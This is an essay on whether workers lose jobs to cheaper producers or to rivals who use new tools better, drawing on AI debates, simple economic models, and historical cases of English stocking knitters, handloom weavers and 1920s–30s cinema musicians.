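# Whether jobs go to cheaper producers regardless of quality: outsourcing and automation as precedents for AI

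## Two claims about who takes a job, and the choice a buyer makes

For more than two centuries, firms have moved work from established workers to cheaper ones, or to machines. This happened to textile workers in England around 1800, and to factory workers and call-centre agents in rich countries in the decades around 2000. It is now happening to translators and freelance writers with generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. When someone loses a job, or the paid tasks inside a job, because someone or something else now does the work, it is usually called displacement.

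Two competing claims about displacement imply different advice for workers. The cheaper-producer claim is that workers lose jobs to whoever delivers faster or cheaper output, even when its quality is lower. The tool-user claim is that they lose jobs to other workers who use a new tool better, so learning the tool protects them.

Outsourcing means paying an outside firm to do work that an organisation's own employees used to do. Offshoring means moving work to another country, either within the same firm or to a supplier. A hospital that replaces its own cleaners with a local contractor outsources without offshoring. A bank that moves its Ohio office to Manila offshores without outsourcing, and a bank that moves the work to a Manila supplier does both. Automation means having a machine or program do tasks that people did. Augmentation means using a tool that helps a worker do a task without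 taking it over. The same software can do either. A translation program augments a translator who drafts with it, but automates the job when the client publishes the raw output.

### The tool-user claim

The claim is older than ChatGPT. Curtis Langlotz argued at the European Congress of Radiology in 2018 that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". *Human, All Too Human?*, a review of AI in medical imaging, quotes this line and extends it to all of healthcare.

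Richard Baldwin, who teaches international economics at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, brought the general version of the claim to a large audience in May 2023. The press release for the World Economic Forum's *Growth Summit 2023* (2023) quotes him: "AI won't take your job – it's someone using AI who will take your job." The line appears in a passage on investment in workers' skills, and people have mostly used it since to argue for training. Baldwin later said he wasn't sure he had coined it. In an interview for Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024), he compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes a job easier without replacing the person using it.

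In an August 2023 interview with *Harvard Business Review*, Lakhani (2023), a Harvard Business School professor who studies workplace technology, made the claim to managers. The headline was "AI Won't Replace Humans — But Humans With AI Will Replace Humans Without AI". He advised companies to run internal bootcamps and build uses of AI for all employees, not only the technical ones.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has probably repeated this claim more persistently than anyone else. Nvidia makes the chips that much of the AI industry runs on. In the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), the transcript of a conference conversation, he calls it "unquestionable" that people will lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI and not to an AI. A year later he softened this slightly. Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won't lose your job to AI*, quotes him as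 saying it is "unlikely most people will lose a job to AI". The article contrasts him with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has said AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

Many of the people who repeat the tool-user claim have something to sell. Nvidia sells AI chips, and Alliance Manchester Business School's *AI won't replace you*, a blog post that warns of "better-prepared colleagues", recommends the school's own four-day course on AI for leaders. That doesn't make the claim false, but their evidence tends to be thin. The Manchester post relies on a survey in which 64% of respondents agreed that AI would improve their performance at work, which is an opinion about productivity and not evidence about who gets dismissed. Angelo reports a more relevant survey by the AI company Writer, in which 60% of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt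 AI. If they do, the tool-user claim will come true at those firms because of a management decision, whether or not the employees who refused were any worse at their jobs.

Huang's own remarks at the Milken conference raise two problems for the claim. He told the audience that earlier information technology was a tool somebody had to use, whereas AI "has the ability to automate". That fits poorly with Baldwin's power drill analogy. He also called AI one of the easiest technologies to use in history, and said that everyone in the room already knew how to program it. If he is right, nearly every rival can learn to use it too, and it is hard to see how that skill could set one worker apart for long.

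The claim also doesn't account for how many workers the employer needs. Suppose a team of ten has a fixed amount of work to do and gets a tool that doubles what each person can do. Five people are now enough. If only five learn the tool, they stay and the claim looks right, but if all ten learn it, five still have to leave. Learning the tool can affect *which* workers leave without changing *how many* do, unless the employer finds a use for the extra output. Business Insider presented a case of this kind alongside Baldwin's phrase. IBM's marketing chief said the company's human-resources staff went from 800 people to 60 as it automated repetitive tasks. The strategy writer Sangeet Paul Choudary has made the related criticism that the slogan assumes the job itself stays the same.

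### The cheaper-producer claim

People who argue the other side often draw on their experience of watching outsourcing. One example is *AI is Like Outsourcing*, a post on the database consultant Brent Ozar's site. It compares a known person, such as a trusted employee, with a stranger, such as a contractor from Upwork or Fiverr (online marketplaces for freelance work). The employee's work is good but expensive and scarce, while the stranger's varies in quality but is cheap and plentiful. The post argues that companies have accepted this trade-off for decades and that AI now offers it for code and text. To database professionals who object that the output is unreliable, it replies: "I'm here to tell you it doesn't matter what you think." The author doesn't celebrate this, and admits to gritting their teeth at the thought of receiving such work as a consumer.

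A software engineer writing at leadprompt.sh (2025) recalls that in the early 2000s the threat to engineers' jobs was cheaper engineers overseas. Many companies that outsourced had problems with quality and communication and later spent more on maintenance, the engineer writes, "but for the most part it worked".

Unions make the argument more heatedly. A July 2025 release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office announced a bill to keep call centres in the United States. In it, Dan Mauer of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) said that companies had offshored customer service to avoid paying union wages and were now using AI to displace jobs, making service worse. He called it a "race to the bottom". In a CWA statement, the union's president, Claude Cummings Jr., also named both offshoring and AI agents as threats to call-centre jobs. The union represents the workers at risk, so it has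 as clear a stake in the argument as Nvidia does.

People who experienced outsourcing have drawn different conclusions from it. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, an essay by a developer who also compares AI to offshoring, predicts that engineers will thrive if they can break work into well-specified pieces and hold the results to a real standard. The best engineering leads had these skills in the offshoring years. This prediction is a version of the tool-user claim in which the user supervises the tool, and it could be true even if far fewer engineers were employed.

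The two claims overlap, because someone who uses AI well may also be the cheaper producer. They differ on what quality a buyer will accept and on whether learning can help a worker keep the job.

### The buyer's choice

Whenever a worker is displaced, a buyer has chosen something else. The buyer may be an employer choosing between staff and a contractor, or a customer choosing between two shops. A simple formula describes most of this choice.

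Let there be a better version of some work, with quality qH and price pH, and a cheaper version with quality qL and price pL. Let v be the amount that a buyer would pay for one full unit of quality. Moving from the better version to the cheaper one loses the buyer v × (qH − qL) in quality and saves pH − pL in money. The buyer therefore takes the cheaper version when

v × (qH − qL) < pH − pL.

Dividing through gives a cut-off: every buyer whose v lies below (pH − pL) / (qH − qL) goes cheap.

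Suppose that everyone must buy one version or the other, and that buyers' values of v are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The better version has quality 1 and price 50. A rival appears with quality 0.7 and price 30. The price gap is 20 and the quality gap is 0.3, so the cut-off is 20 / 0.3, or about 67. About two thirds of buyers have a v below that, and they switch to the rival.

If that rival is replaced by a much worse one, with a quality of 0.5 and a price of only 1, the cut-off is 49 / 0.5 = 98, and 98% of buyers leave. The worse rival therefore takes far more of the market than the first one did.

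This is the core of the cheaper-producer claim, but the popular wording "regardless of quality" goes too far, because buyers in the formula weigh quality against price. If the rival at price 30 had quality 0.4 instead of 0.7, it would win only a third of the buyers. A big enough fall in price can still outweigh lower quality, but the outcome also depends on the spread of v. If every buyer in some trade had a v above 70, as might be true of people choosing a heart surgeon, the rival with quality 0.7 and price 30 would sell nothing.

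The old producers can cut their own price to compete. To keep half the market, they must cut it from 50 to 45 against the rival priced at 30, or to 26 against the rival priced at 1. Some displacement therefore never shows up as lost jobs, because people keep the work but earn much less.

The same formula covers the tool-user claim. If the skilled producers adopt the new tool themselves, keep their quality at 1 and cut their price from 50 to 20, the cut-off against the rival at price 1 drops from 98 to 38. They then hold 62% of the market instead of 2%. Mastering the tool protects them here, but how much depends less on their diligence than on how far the tool lowers the cost of good work and whether it also raises the quality of the cheap rival's work.

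The v in this choice is the buyer's, and the buyer is often not the person who uses the service. A telephone company chooses the call centre, but its customers wait on hold. If they can't easily switch to another company, the company's v may be low however much they care about quality.

### When the buyer cannot see quality

All this assumes that buyers know the quality of both producers' work, but often they don't. A firm that commissions a Japanese version of its manual usually has nobody who can read it. Quality is hidden when the buyer cannot judge it before paying, and sometimes the buyer cannot judge it afterwards either.

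The economist George Akerlof worked out the consequences in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as the main example. In the market he describes, sellers know whether their car is sound, but buyers know only the average quality, so they will pay no more than an average car is worth. At that price the owners of the best cars keep them. That lowers the average, so buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

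In his numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner will sell any car whose quality is no higher than the price, and buyers value each unit of quality one and a half times as much as owners do. At a price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, which is worth three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. This is true at every price, so no car is sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

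In the worked example, the rival offers quality 0.7 at a price of 30. If half the sellers who charge 50 secretly deliver quality 0.7 as well, a buyer who can't tell them apart expects 0.85 for the higher price. The quality gap shrinks to 0.15 and the cut-off rises to 133, above every buyer's v. The honest producers of good work lose all their customers, including those who cared most about quality and would have paid for it.

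Cheaper producers can therefore also win jobs when buyers can't see quality. These buyers may not want worse work, whereas buyers who can see the quality accept worse work because the saving is worth it to them. Akerlof discussed institutions that counteract the effect of hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences, so it matters whether a given trade has any of them.

Buyers can also misjudge the quality of the cheap version. The writer Cory Doctorow's main complaint in *AI can't do your job* (2025), on his blog Pluralistic, is that an AI salesman can persuade a boss to replace a worker with a chatbot that isn't up to the work. In the formula, the boss has overestimated qL. Contractors can exploit the same kind of misjudgment by cutting whatever part of a service the contract doesn't measure.

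Employers often can't observe how much effort their workers make. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an employer who cannot write effort into a contract and has to pay extra to get it. AI makes all work easier in the model, but it makes satisfactory work easier by the largest margin. Workers with AI can get an acceptable result with little effort, so the employer must offer a larger bonus to get excellent work. The employer may then replace well-paid, high-effort jobs with badly paid, low-effort ones, even where the good jobs create more value in total. The result is theoretical, with no data behind it yet, but it shows that employers could settle for worse work without being deceived, and that workers who have AI could be worse off.

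### What the cheap version really costs

The price on the invoice is seldom all that the buyer pays. Somebody has to specify the job, check what comes back and deal with whatever slips through. These costs belong in pL:

true price = invoice price + cost of specifying and checking + chance of failure × cost of a failure.

Take the near-free rival again, with quality 0.5 and an invoice price of 1. Say checking costs 20, and there is a 5% chance of a failure that costs 200, which adds another 10. The true price is 31, the cut-off falls from 98 to 38, and the better version keeps most of its buyers. (The quality gap of 0.5 still stands for the ordinary shortfall that a buyer lives with. Counting the same defect both there and among the failures would be cheating.)

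For AI the checking term may be the one that matters most. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm in which AI completes a share r of the tasks and workers do the rest by hand. The workers also check every AI output and redo the ones that contain a hallucination, the usual term for a confident falsehood from a language model. Doing a task by hand takes one unit of time, checking takes t<sub>v</sub>, redoing takes t<sub>r</sub>, and hallucinations occur at a rate h. The labour needed is

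(1 − r) + (t<sub>v</sub> + h × t<sub>r</sub>) × r.

Under the model's assumptions, checking and redoing a task each take less than one unit of labour but together take more than one, so a task that the AI gets wrong takes more labour than doing it by hand from the start. The firm saves labour only if t<sub>v</sub> + h × t<sub>r</sub> is below one. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI handles half the tasks, checking takes 0.4, redoing takes 0.7 and one output in five is wrong. The firm then needs 77% of its former labour. If checking takes 0.9 instead, the firm needs 102%, so the AI no longer saves labour even though its error rate is the same.

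The model also requires the firm to employ workers who know enough to do the tasks they check, which affects who keeps a job. One commenter on *AI is Like Outsourcing* says that perhaps 90% of AI-written code is great and that it takes a senior person to spot the flaws in the rest. If so, checking protects the jobs of some experienced people but does little for juniors.

A buyer can skip the checking or leave the failures to somebody else. The buyer's estimate of the true price then leaves out problems that fall on other people, such as a caller who gives up or whoever maintains the software five years later. In the leadprompt.sh account, the maintenance bills arrived after the decision to offshore.

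### New demand

So far everyone has had to buy. Now suppose buyers can buy nothing when neither version is worth its price. Before the rival enters, only people with v above 50, half of the total, buy the better version. When the rival enters with quality 0.5 and price 1, again ignoring checking costs, 96 in every 100 people buy the cheap version, two buy the better one and two buy nothing. The number of customers per 100 people therefore nearly doubles, from 50 to 98.

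In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Watt's more efficient steam engine had led people to burn more coal, not less. Fortune reported that the economist Torsten Slok thinks the same is happening with call centres, with firms buying more of their work because AI has made it cheaper.

How much this helps workers depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. In the model, hiring an AI worker is the same as buying AI software, since either fills a position at a certain cost per period. AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when elasticity is low and almost nothing when it is high. Surprisingly, displacement is smaller when AI is much cheaper than people, because cheap AI makes firms expand and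 expanding firms keep employing humans.

In the worked example, the market nearly doubled, and the makers of the better version still lost 48 of their 50 customers. New demand saves jobs if the expanded trade still needs people, but it saves the old workers' jobs only if the trade still needs those workers.

### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks*, roughly, that less impressive machines threaten jobs more than impressive ones do. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either labour or capital (machines and software). Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, which affects demand for workers in two ways. The displacement effect is the direct loss of the work people did in those tasks. The productivity effect raises demand for people in the tasks that machines haven't taken, because cheaper production lets prices fall and output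 grow.

The displacement effect is the same size whether the machine is far better than the workers or barely competitive, because it replaces them at the task either way. The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. The worst case for workers is therefore so-so automation, meaning technology that is just cheap enough for firms to adopt but does little to lower costs.

A machine that is much cheaper than the workers it replaces can eliminate fewer jobs than one that is only slightly cheaper, because lower prices lead customers to buy more. Suppose an industry has 100 workers, wages are its only cost, and its prices fall in proportion to its costs. A machine takes over the work of ten of them, and customers spend the same total as before. If the machine is 2% cheaper than the ten workers, total costs fall by 0.2%, customers buy 0.2% more, and employment settles at about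 90. If it is 80% cheaper, total costs fall by 8%, customers buy nearly 9% more, and employment recovers to about 98. If demand were twice as responsive to price, the 80% cheaper machine would raise employment to about 106.

The buyer's formula shows why firms adopt such machines at all. If a producer charges 50 and a rival offers equal quality for 49, the rival takes every customer while saving each one only 1, so a small saving can cause large-scale displacement. A technology that seems brilliant can also turn out to be so-so if the firm pays almost nothing for the output but then pays people to check it line by line.

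Acemoglu and Restrepo add a third force, the reinstatement effect, which is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. They read American industry data as showing that employment grew more slowly over the three decades before 2019 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity growth slowed. This finding is about total employment, and a weaver's trade can still vanish when new tasks are plentiful if those tasks go to other people.

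### Four questions for every case

To tell the two claims apart in an actual trade, we need to know whether the replacement work was worse, whether being skilled or mastering the new tool protected the old workers, who did the work afterwards, and what happened to its price.

| Question | Favours the cheaper-producer claim | Favours the tool-user claim | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the replacement work worse? | Yes, by some stated measure, and buyers took it anyway | No, tool users matched or improved on the old work | It was better and needed no skilled user |
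| Did skill or mastery of the tool protect the old workers? | No, those who learned the tool went too | Yes, those who learned it stayed and the others left | Something else protected them, such as a law or a union contract |
| Who did the work afterwards? | Cheaper people, or machines with cheap minders | People in the same occupation who had mastered the tool | Nobody, because demand for the work itself disappeared |
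| What happened to its price? | It fell a good deal | It fell or held, while tool users' earnings kept up | It barely moved, as with so-so automation |

No single answer settles a case. A fall in price fits both claims, since a skilled worker with a better tool also costs less per piece. The first two questions are the most useful when taken together, because only the cheaper-producer claim predicts both worse output and no protection from learning the tool. If the cheaper work was as good as the old and learning the tool still protected nobody, neither claim explains the case.

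Some cases will partly support both claims. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes a study of the freelance site Upwork, which found that work in the fields most exposed to AI has shifted towards cheaper, less experienced freelancers. The researchers attribute this to AI narrowing the gap between these freelancers and the experts. If they are right, the winners both use AI and charge less, and the experienced freelancers who lose work to them could learn to use the same tool without regaining their old advantage.

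## English stocking knitters and handloom weavers, 1780 to 1850

In 1811, stocking knitters in the English Midlands began breaking into workshops and smashing the machines. One of their main complaints was that employers were using them to make bad stockings.

Framework knitters made stockings on the stocking frame, a machine worked by hand and foot. By tradition, William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman, built the first one in 1589. Merchants called hosiers supplied the yarn, paid the knitters by the piece and sold the stockings. *Framework Knitting in the Parish of Alfreton, 1670-1870* (D'Arcy, 2011) quotes a framesmith who priced a new frame at 13 to 15 guineas in 1779. Few knitters could afford that, so most rented theirs.

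### Fashioned stockings and cut-ups

A frame held a row of hooked needles, with one loop of yarn on each. The knitter laid a thread across the row, pressed it into new loops and drew the old loops over them. A leg tapers, so the knitter also had to shape the fabric. *Technology A-M*, part of the Knitting Together website on the industry's history, describes how the knitter narrowed the stocking by moving the two or three outermost loops at an edge one needle inwards. One needle then carried two loops, and the next row was one loop shorter. Moving the loops outwards widened the stocking. Knitters called this shaping fashioning, and it was slow but left finished edges that made a neat seam.

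To make cut-up stockings, the knitter made a broad, straight piece of fabric on a wide frame instead of knitting each stocking to shape. Someone then cut stocking shapes out of the fabric and sewed them up. Cutting broke the loops, so the edges unravelled unless the sewer bound them carefully, and the binding made the seam bulkier.

The knitters said that these stockings were poor and that buyers couldn't tell. The *Nottingham Review* of December 1811, quoted in *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006), called the goods "of little worth" and "deceptive to the eye". The newspaper also said such goods were ruining the trade's reputation, which would hurt the makers of good stockings too.

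Markin Book Review summarises the evidence that James Tarratt, a Nottingham lace manufacturer, gave to a parliamentary committee in 1812. Although an employer, he took the knitters' side on cut-ups, and he described a similar problem in lace. A cheap kind called single press lost its shape in the first wash and was worthless afterwards, and a buyer could find that out only by washing it.

It is harder to establish how much cheaper the cut-ups were. John Coltman, a Leicester hosier, told the committee that stockings of this sort sold abroad at 3 shillings a pair, and that English hosiers had "no chance" there without something equally cheap. An older dispute gives a rough idea of how much a thinner stocking saved. Knitters in Tewkesbury had made stockings that looked like Nottingham's but used fewer threads of yarn, and according to Tewkesbury History's *Tewkesbury's Stockingers, Part I*,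 they undercut Nottingham by up to 25%.

The hosiers denied any fraud. Luddite Bicentenary's *13th July 1812* (2012), a summary of their evidence, reports that two of them argued the goods sold because they were cheap. On their account, buyers were making an ordinary choice between quality and price. Both sides may have been right about different customers, and the committee could not count how many knew what they were buying.

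### The frame-breaking of 1811 and 1812

The second grievance was the use of workers who hadn't completed the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. Murray State University's pages on the Luddites describe the anger at these workers, who were called "colts". The two grievances were connected. Randall writes that wide frames took much less skill, so women and apprentices could work them after little training. People from outside the trade had also bought frames to rent out, which brought in more knitters. Contemporary papers printed in Russell's *The Luddites* (1906) mention frames at Kimberley that the rioters destroyed because the holder taught knitting to people who weren't apprentices.

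Some accounts add that parishes flooded the trade with pauper children. D'Arcy found that in Alfreton, Derbyshire, only eight of the 37 pauper apprenticeships between 1805 and 1824 were with knitters. That is one parish, but it suggests that most of the newcomers entered the trade in other ways.

The first attacks came in early 1811, when knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without wrecking them. The hosiers concerned wouldn't compromise, and in March a crowd broke about fifty frames. Hosiers in Nottingham then recommended paying the old rates for fashioned work. This arrangement seems to have held over the summer and broken down in the autumn. In November, letters signed "Ned Lud" began to arrive.

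At the house of a hosier in Bulwell, the attackers smashed all the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. They don't seem to have objected to wide frames in themselves, since knitters had long used them for pantaloons without dispute. Attackers soon also targeted frames worked at reduced rates and some worked by women. One letter to a hosier called George Rowbottom demanded that he give out only work that was "full price full fashion and proper price and size". The complaint about quality seems to have been sincere, but it was also about wages. The knitters believed that a charter from Charles II let them destroy frames that made deceitful goods, but it gave them no such power over low pay.

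Russell gives a total of 624 frames destroyed by the end of February 1812. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death that winter.

### What the knitters asked of Parliament

A committee led by Gravenor Henson then organised a knitters' petition for a law to regulate the trade. The petition went well at first. In May 1812 a select committee reported that "fraudulent work" was the main cause of the trade's decline, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *27th May 1812* (2012). The select committee recommended banning cut-ups and single-press lace. However, it had heard evidence from only one hosier.

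In July many hosiers came before the committee, and one threatened to dismiss 40 or 50 workers if the bill passed. Luddite Bicentenary's *16th July 1812* (2012) records that the committee changed its mind and advised Parliament to drop certain hosiery clauses. The committee still favoured rules for lace, because it believed better quality would encourage people to buy more of it.

The House of Lords rejected the bill on 24 July. Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012) reprints the debate, in which the Earl of Lauderdale objected to banning a cheap article "in great demand" to make room for an expensive one. He compared it to banning worsted stockings in the belief that everybody would then wear silk. Anyone can tell worsted from silk, so his comparison doesn't address the knitters' argument that buyers couldn't tell a cut-up stocking from a fashioned one.

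When a second bill reached the Commons in 1819, the member of Parliament Joseph Hume said that a ban on cheap hosiery would put more than 3,000 people out of work (Hansard, *Frame-Work Knitters Bill*). He suggested a legal mark for better stockings instead. A mark would have helped buyers who cared about quality find it, while letting others keep buying the cheap stockings. It would also have tested the knitters' claim, since poor sales of marked stockings would have shown that buyers were choosing the cheap ones knowingly. Parliament never imposed the ban, and in 1843 the knitters were petitioning against cut-ups again.

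### What happened to the knitters

Knitters as a group lost income more than they lost jobs. Knitting Together's *The 1844 Royal Commission* counts 29,595 frames in use in 1812 and 48,482 in 1844, an increase of nearly two thirds. Victoria County History's *The City of Leicester* (1958) reports that the piece rate for one type of stocking in Leicester fell from 7s. 6d. a dozen in 1815 to 4s. 6d. in 1841, and for another from 15s. to 7s. 3d. It questions the claim by witnesses in the 1840s that weekly wages had halved. In its account, wages stood still while living conditions got much worse. Knitting Together puts the fall in wages between 1814 and 1844 at up to 40%.

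It is much less clear that cut-ups were to blame. The slump had at least three other causes.

One factor was fashion, as men gave up knee breeches for trousers. Knitting Together's *Nineteenth Century Fashions 1800-1850* quotes the Leicester writer William Gardiner on how stockings shrank to "half hose", or socks. The change destroyed the market for fine, decorated stockings, where skilled knitters had the greatest advantage.

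The hosiers blamed the war with Napoleon for all of the knitters' hardship, and they were partly right about 1811. Britain's blockade of Napoleon's ports had led the United States to close its ports to British ships in 1809, and two bad harvests then raised the price of food. But war can't explain the hardship of the next thirty years. The Victoria County History dates the peak of production to 1815 and finds that exports of cotton and woollen hosiery held up after that but didn't grow.

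The third was overcrowding, which Richard Muggeridge, the commissioner who investigated the trade in the 1840s, considered a main cause. Frame rent made it worse because a middleman collected rent on every frame, even if its user had only two days' work that week, so he earned more by spreading the work over too many knitters. One man told Muggeridge's inquiry that he had paid £180 over 22 years to rent a frame worth £9.

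In 1843 a hosiery agent in New York wrote that the market there for Leicester stockings had almost disappeared, partly because their quality had got worse and partly because German stockings were cheaper. This supports what the *Nottingham Review* had predicted, but it is only one letter and exports as a whole had held up, so I would not give it much weight.

 The overall judgement has to be that cut-ups were one cause among several, and probably a smaller one than the oversupply of knitters.

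Knitters did benefit from learning the new tool, the wide frame. In 1843 a man could make 11 or 12 shillings a week on a wide frame, against 7 on a narrow one. Engels, in *Condition of the Working Class in England*, also blamed the knitters' ruin on the larger frames, because most knitters still used old single frames and could barely compete. Muggeridge noted that pay had held up better in the few fancy branches that took skill. This is evidence for the tool-user claim, though a knitter who rented a frame wasn't free to pick the better kind. *The Framework Knitters of Derbyshire* (1951) counts 466 wide frames and 5,697 narrow ones in the county in 1844. The manufacturer William Biggs estimated in 1841 that average earnings of 6 or 7 shillings were, after deductions, less than half their 1815 level. If he was right, even the wide-frame men of 1843 were earning no more than an average knitter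 had in 1815.

The replacement stockings had a worse finish and worse seams than the knitters' own, although nobody measured how much worse. Mastering the wide frame partly protected some knitters. The work stayed in the trade but spread to women, young people and newcomers, and the pay for making a dozen stockings fell by 40 to 50%.

### Machine-spun yarn

In spinning, by contrast, the machines made yarn that was cheaper and often better. English hand spinners had struggled to make cotton thread strong enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads that a loom holds taut, so weavers generally used linen instead. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, made strong, even cotton thread by drawing the fibers through pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before. Ten years later, Samuel Crompton's mule could spin thread fine enough for muslin.

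Hand-spun yarn, the older product, had a hidden-quality problem too. Styles's *Spinners and the Law* describes how Parliament passed a series of acts between 1777 and 1791 to set up inspectorates in nearly a third of English counties, to catch hand spinners of worsted who cheated when they wound their yarn onto reels. This was fraud over measure, so it is little evidence of how even the thread was.

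In the price series printed in Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton trade, a pound of fine cotton yarn fell from 38 shillings in 1786 to under 7 in 1807. The cheaper producer won, but quality also rose, so this case doesn't show that work goes to cheaper producers even when their quality is lower. Women who spun by hand in cottages soon lost the work, despite their skill, to mills where women and children tended the water frames and men mostly ran the larger mules.

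### The handloom weavers

Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the flood of yarn in the 1780s expanded handloom weaving and raised weavers' earnings in the 1790s, the trade's "golden age". High earnings then made it more profitable to develop a machine that would save weavers' labour. Manufacturers could adopt even a fairly inefficient power loom, because the labour it saved was so expensive. The early power loom therefore looks a lot like so-so automation.

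The usual figures for cotton come from the statistician George Henry Wood, who published them in 1910. He estimated that there were about 184,000 handloom weavers in 1806 and about 240,000 in both 1820 and 1830. The number then fell to 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850. Earnings fell much sooner, from over 20 shillings a week around 1805 to roughly 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. They stayed near that level as the number of weavers declined.

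Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820. Richard Guest, who wrote a history of the cotton trade in 1823, estimated that a very good hand weaver made two pieces of shirting a week, while a fifteen-year-old tending two power looms made seven. At that rate, each power loom did the work of 1.75 good hand weavers, and all 14,000 did the work of about 25,000, roughly a tenth of the handloom workforce. That is too few to explain a fall in pay of more than half. Plain weaving was quick to learn, and too many people had learned it during the good years. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, enough to replace 175,000 weavers at the same rate, and from then on power looms were clearly the main threat.

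Power looms took over coarse, plain cloth first. Early power looms snapped delicate threads, and even coarse cotton warps needed strengthening. Randall mentions William Radcliffe's patented dressing machine, which did this. In April 1812 a Stockport manufacturer, Thomas Garside, received a letter threatening to burn his factory unless he removed his dressing machine. Hand weavers kept weaving fine muslins and patterned cloths into the 1830s and 1840s, until better power looms could make those too.

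Plain cloth from steam looms doesn't seem to have been worse than handwoven cloth. Guest thought it was better, because a steam loom struck each thread into place with the same force every time and a tired weaver didn't. Being able to weave cloth that the machines couldn't yet make protected weavers for ten or twenty years.

Learning to use the power loom was hardly an option for most of the men. The loom needed a mill and an engine, so they couldn't set one up at home, and mill owners mostly hired women and teenagers because they cost less than grown men. Many of the men stayed at their handlooms because they had no alternative. Parliament did not help them. In 1812 a committee answered the cotton workers' petitions with deep regret for their distress but rejected "interference of the legislature with the freedom of trade", as quoted by The Victorian Web. Cloth became far cheaper, though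 some of the fall in price came from cheaper yarn and raw cotton.

The weavers' case supports the claim that jobs go to cheaper producers and that skill protects no one for long, but it does not show that this happens regardless of quality.

Allen's argument may also explain why steam power took so much longer to reach the knitters. Weavers were expensive to employ when inventors began developing the power loom, whereas knitters were cheap, and their employers earned rent from the hand frames. Hosiery production moved into factories on a large scale only after 1870. Many older men then lost their work altogether, and in 1890 fourteen or fifteen old Leicester stockingers were selling firewood for a living. By 1891 the industry employed 190 women for every 100 men.

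## Cinema musicians and telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

In 1930 sound films were putting thousands of cinema musicians out of work, and American telephone companies were replacing the young women at their switchboards with automatic equipment. Few people in either job could keep it by learning to use the new machine. That June Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, reminded the union's delegates that English workers had once destroyed weaving machines, and said "It availed them nothing" (*President's Report to Boston Convention*, International Musician, 1930).

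### Music in silent cinemas

Small silent cinemas hired a pianist or an organist, and large ones hired an orchestra, whose conductor fitted music to the picture, often from a list of cues that came with the film. In *Music History*, Kelley (2010) describes how the players also accompanied vaudeville acts between films. Exhibitors had first tried showing films without music, but according to International Musician (1931) the "wonted glamour of the theatre" was missing. Weber reckoned that films had then increased the number of theatre musicians at least tenfold, so silent film had created most of the jobs that sound film later destroyed.

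His 1930 report records 19,250 theatre musicians in 1928–29, on a weekly payroll of $960,623. That is about $50 each, so a ten-piece orchestra cost a theatre about $26,000 a year. Sound equipment cost very roughly $5,000 to $20,000 to install in the late 1920s, depending on the size of the theatre, plus servicing. A theatre that paid $10,000 and dismissed ten players recovered the installation cost in 20 weeks. A small theatre with one pianist would have needed about two years to recover even $5,000. Small theatres bought the equipment anyway, because by 1930 Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films.

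A year after Weber's first count, the number of musicians in theatres had fallen 28% to 13,860. The number of local unions with no theatre musicians rose from 134 to 322. Those who stayed still earned about $49 a week. The musicians had a union pay scale and lost their jobs outright, rather than working for less and less as the handloom weavers had.

The American Federation of Musicians now puts the total loss at about 22,000 jobs. That is probably a little high, since the union's own first survey found only 19,780 musicians in theatres. The Depression also makes it hard to say how much of the later unemployment came from sound. In 1931, Britain's Minister of Labour told Parliament that 4,478 musicians were registered as unemployed, but could not say how many had lost their work to talking films (Hansard, 1931). The first American losses are easier to attribute to sound because they came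 before the slump had gone far. Exhibitors Herald World (1929), a cinema trade paper, reported late that year that 5,000 musicians were already out of work.

### The campaign against canned music

In the autumn of 1929 the union ran an advertisement in about 600 newspapers. The drawing, described in Time's *Music*, showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. In the caption, the union asked whether "the substitution for real music" was a success. The union was prepared to spend up to $500,000, which it raised from its members in theatre orchestras. In 1930 it set up the Music Defense League, whose advertisements, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, urged the public to demand human players.

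Weber's main argument was about quality. He told the convention that recorded music was meant to make the product cheaper, not better, and that the savings went to the promoters instead of the theatre-goer. He also thought a strike would be useless, so the customers were the only people he could appeal to. By 1930 the theatres' weekly payroll for musicians had dropped by about $282,000, so they saved more in two weeks than the union planned to spend on the whole campaign.

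In Kelley's account, the public didn't take the musicians' side. The usual rough estimates show American cinema attendance rising from about 65 million a week in 1928 to 90 million in 1930. *Canned Music* (1930), a report in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, described the union's own Hollywood members as lukewarm about the campaign because recording paid them £2 an hour. That was nearly $10, so five hours in a studio paid as much as a week in a theatre.

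The stocking knitters had complained that buyers couldn't recognise bad work. Weber couldn't say the same of cinema audiences, because they could hear the loudspeaker for themselves. His advertisements could urge people to care more about live music, but not reveal a defect they had missed.

### Was a talking film a worse product?

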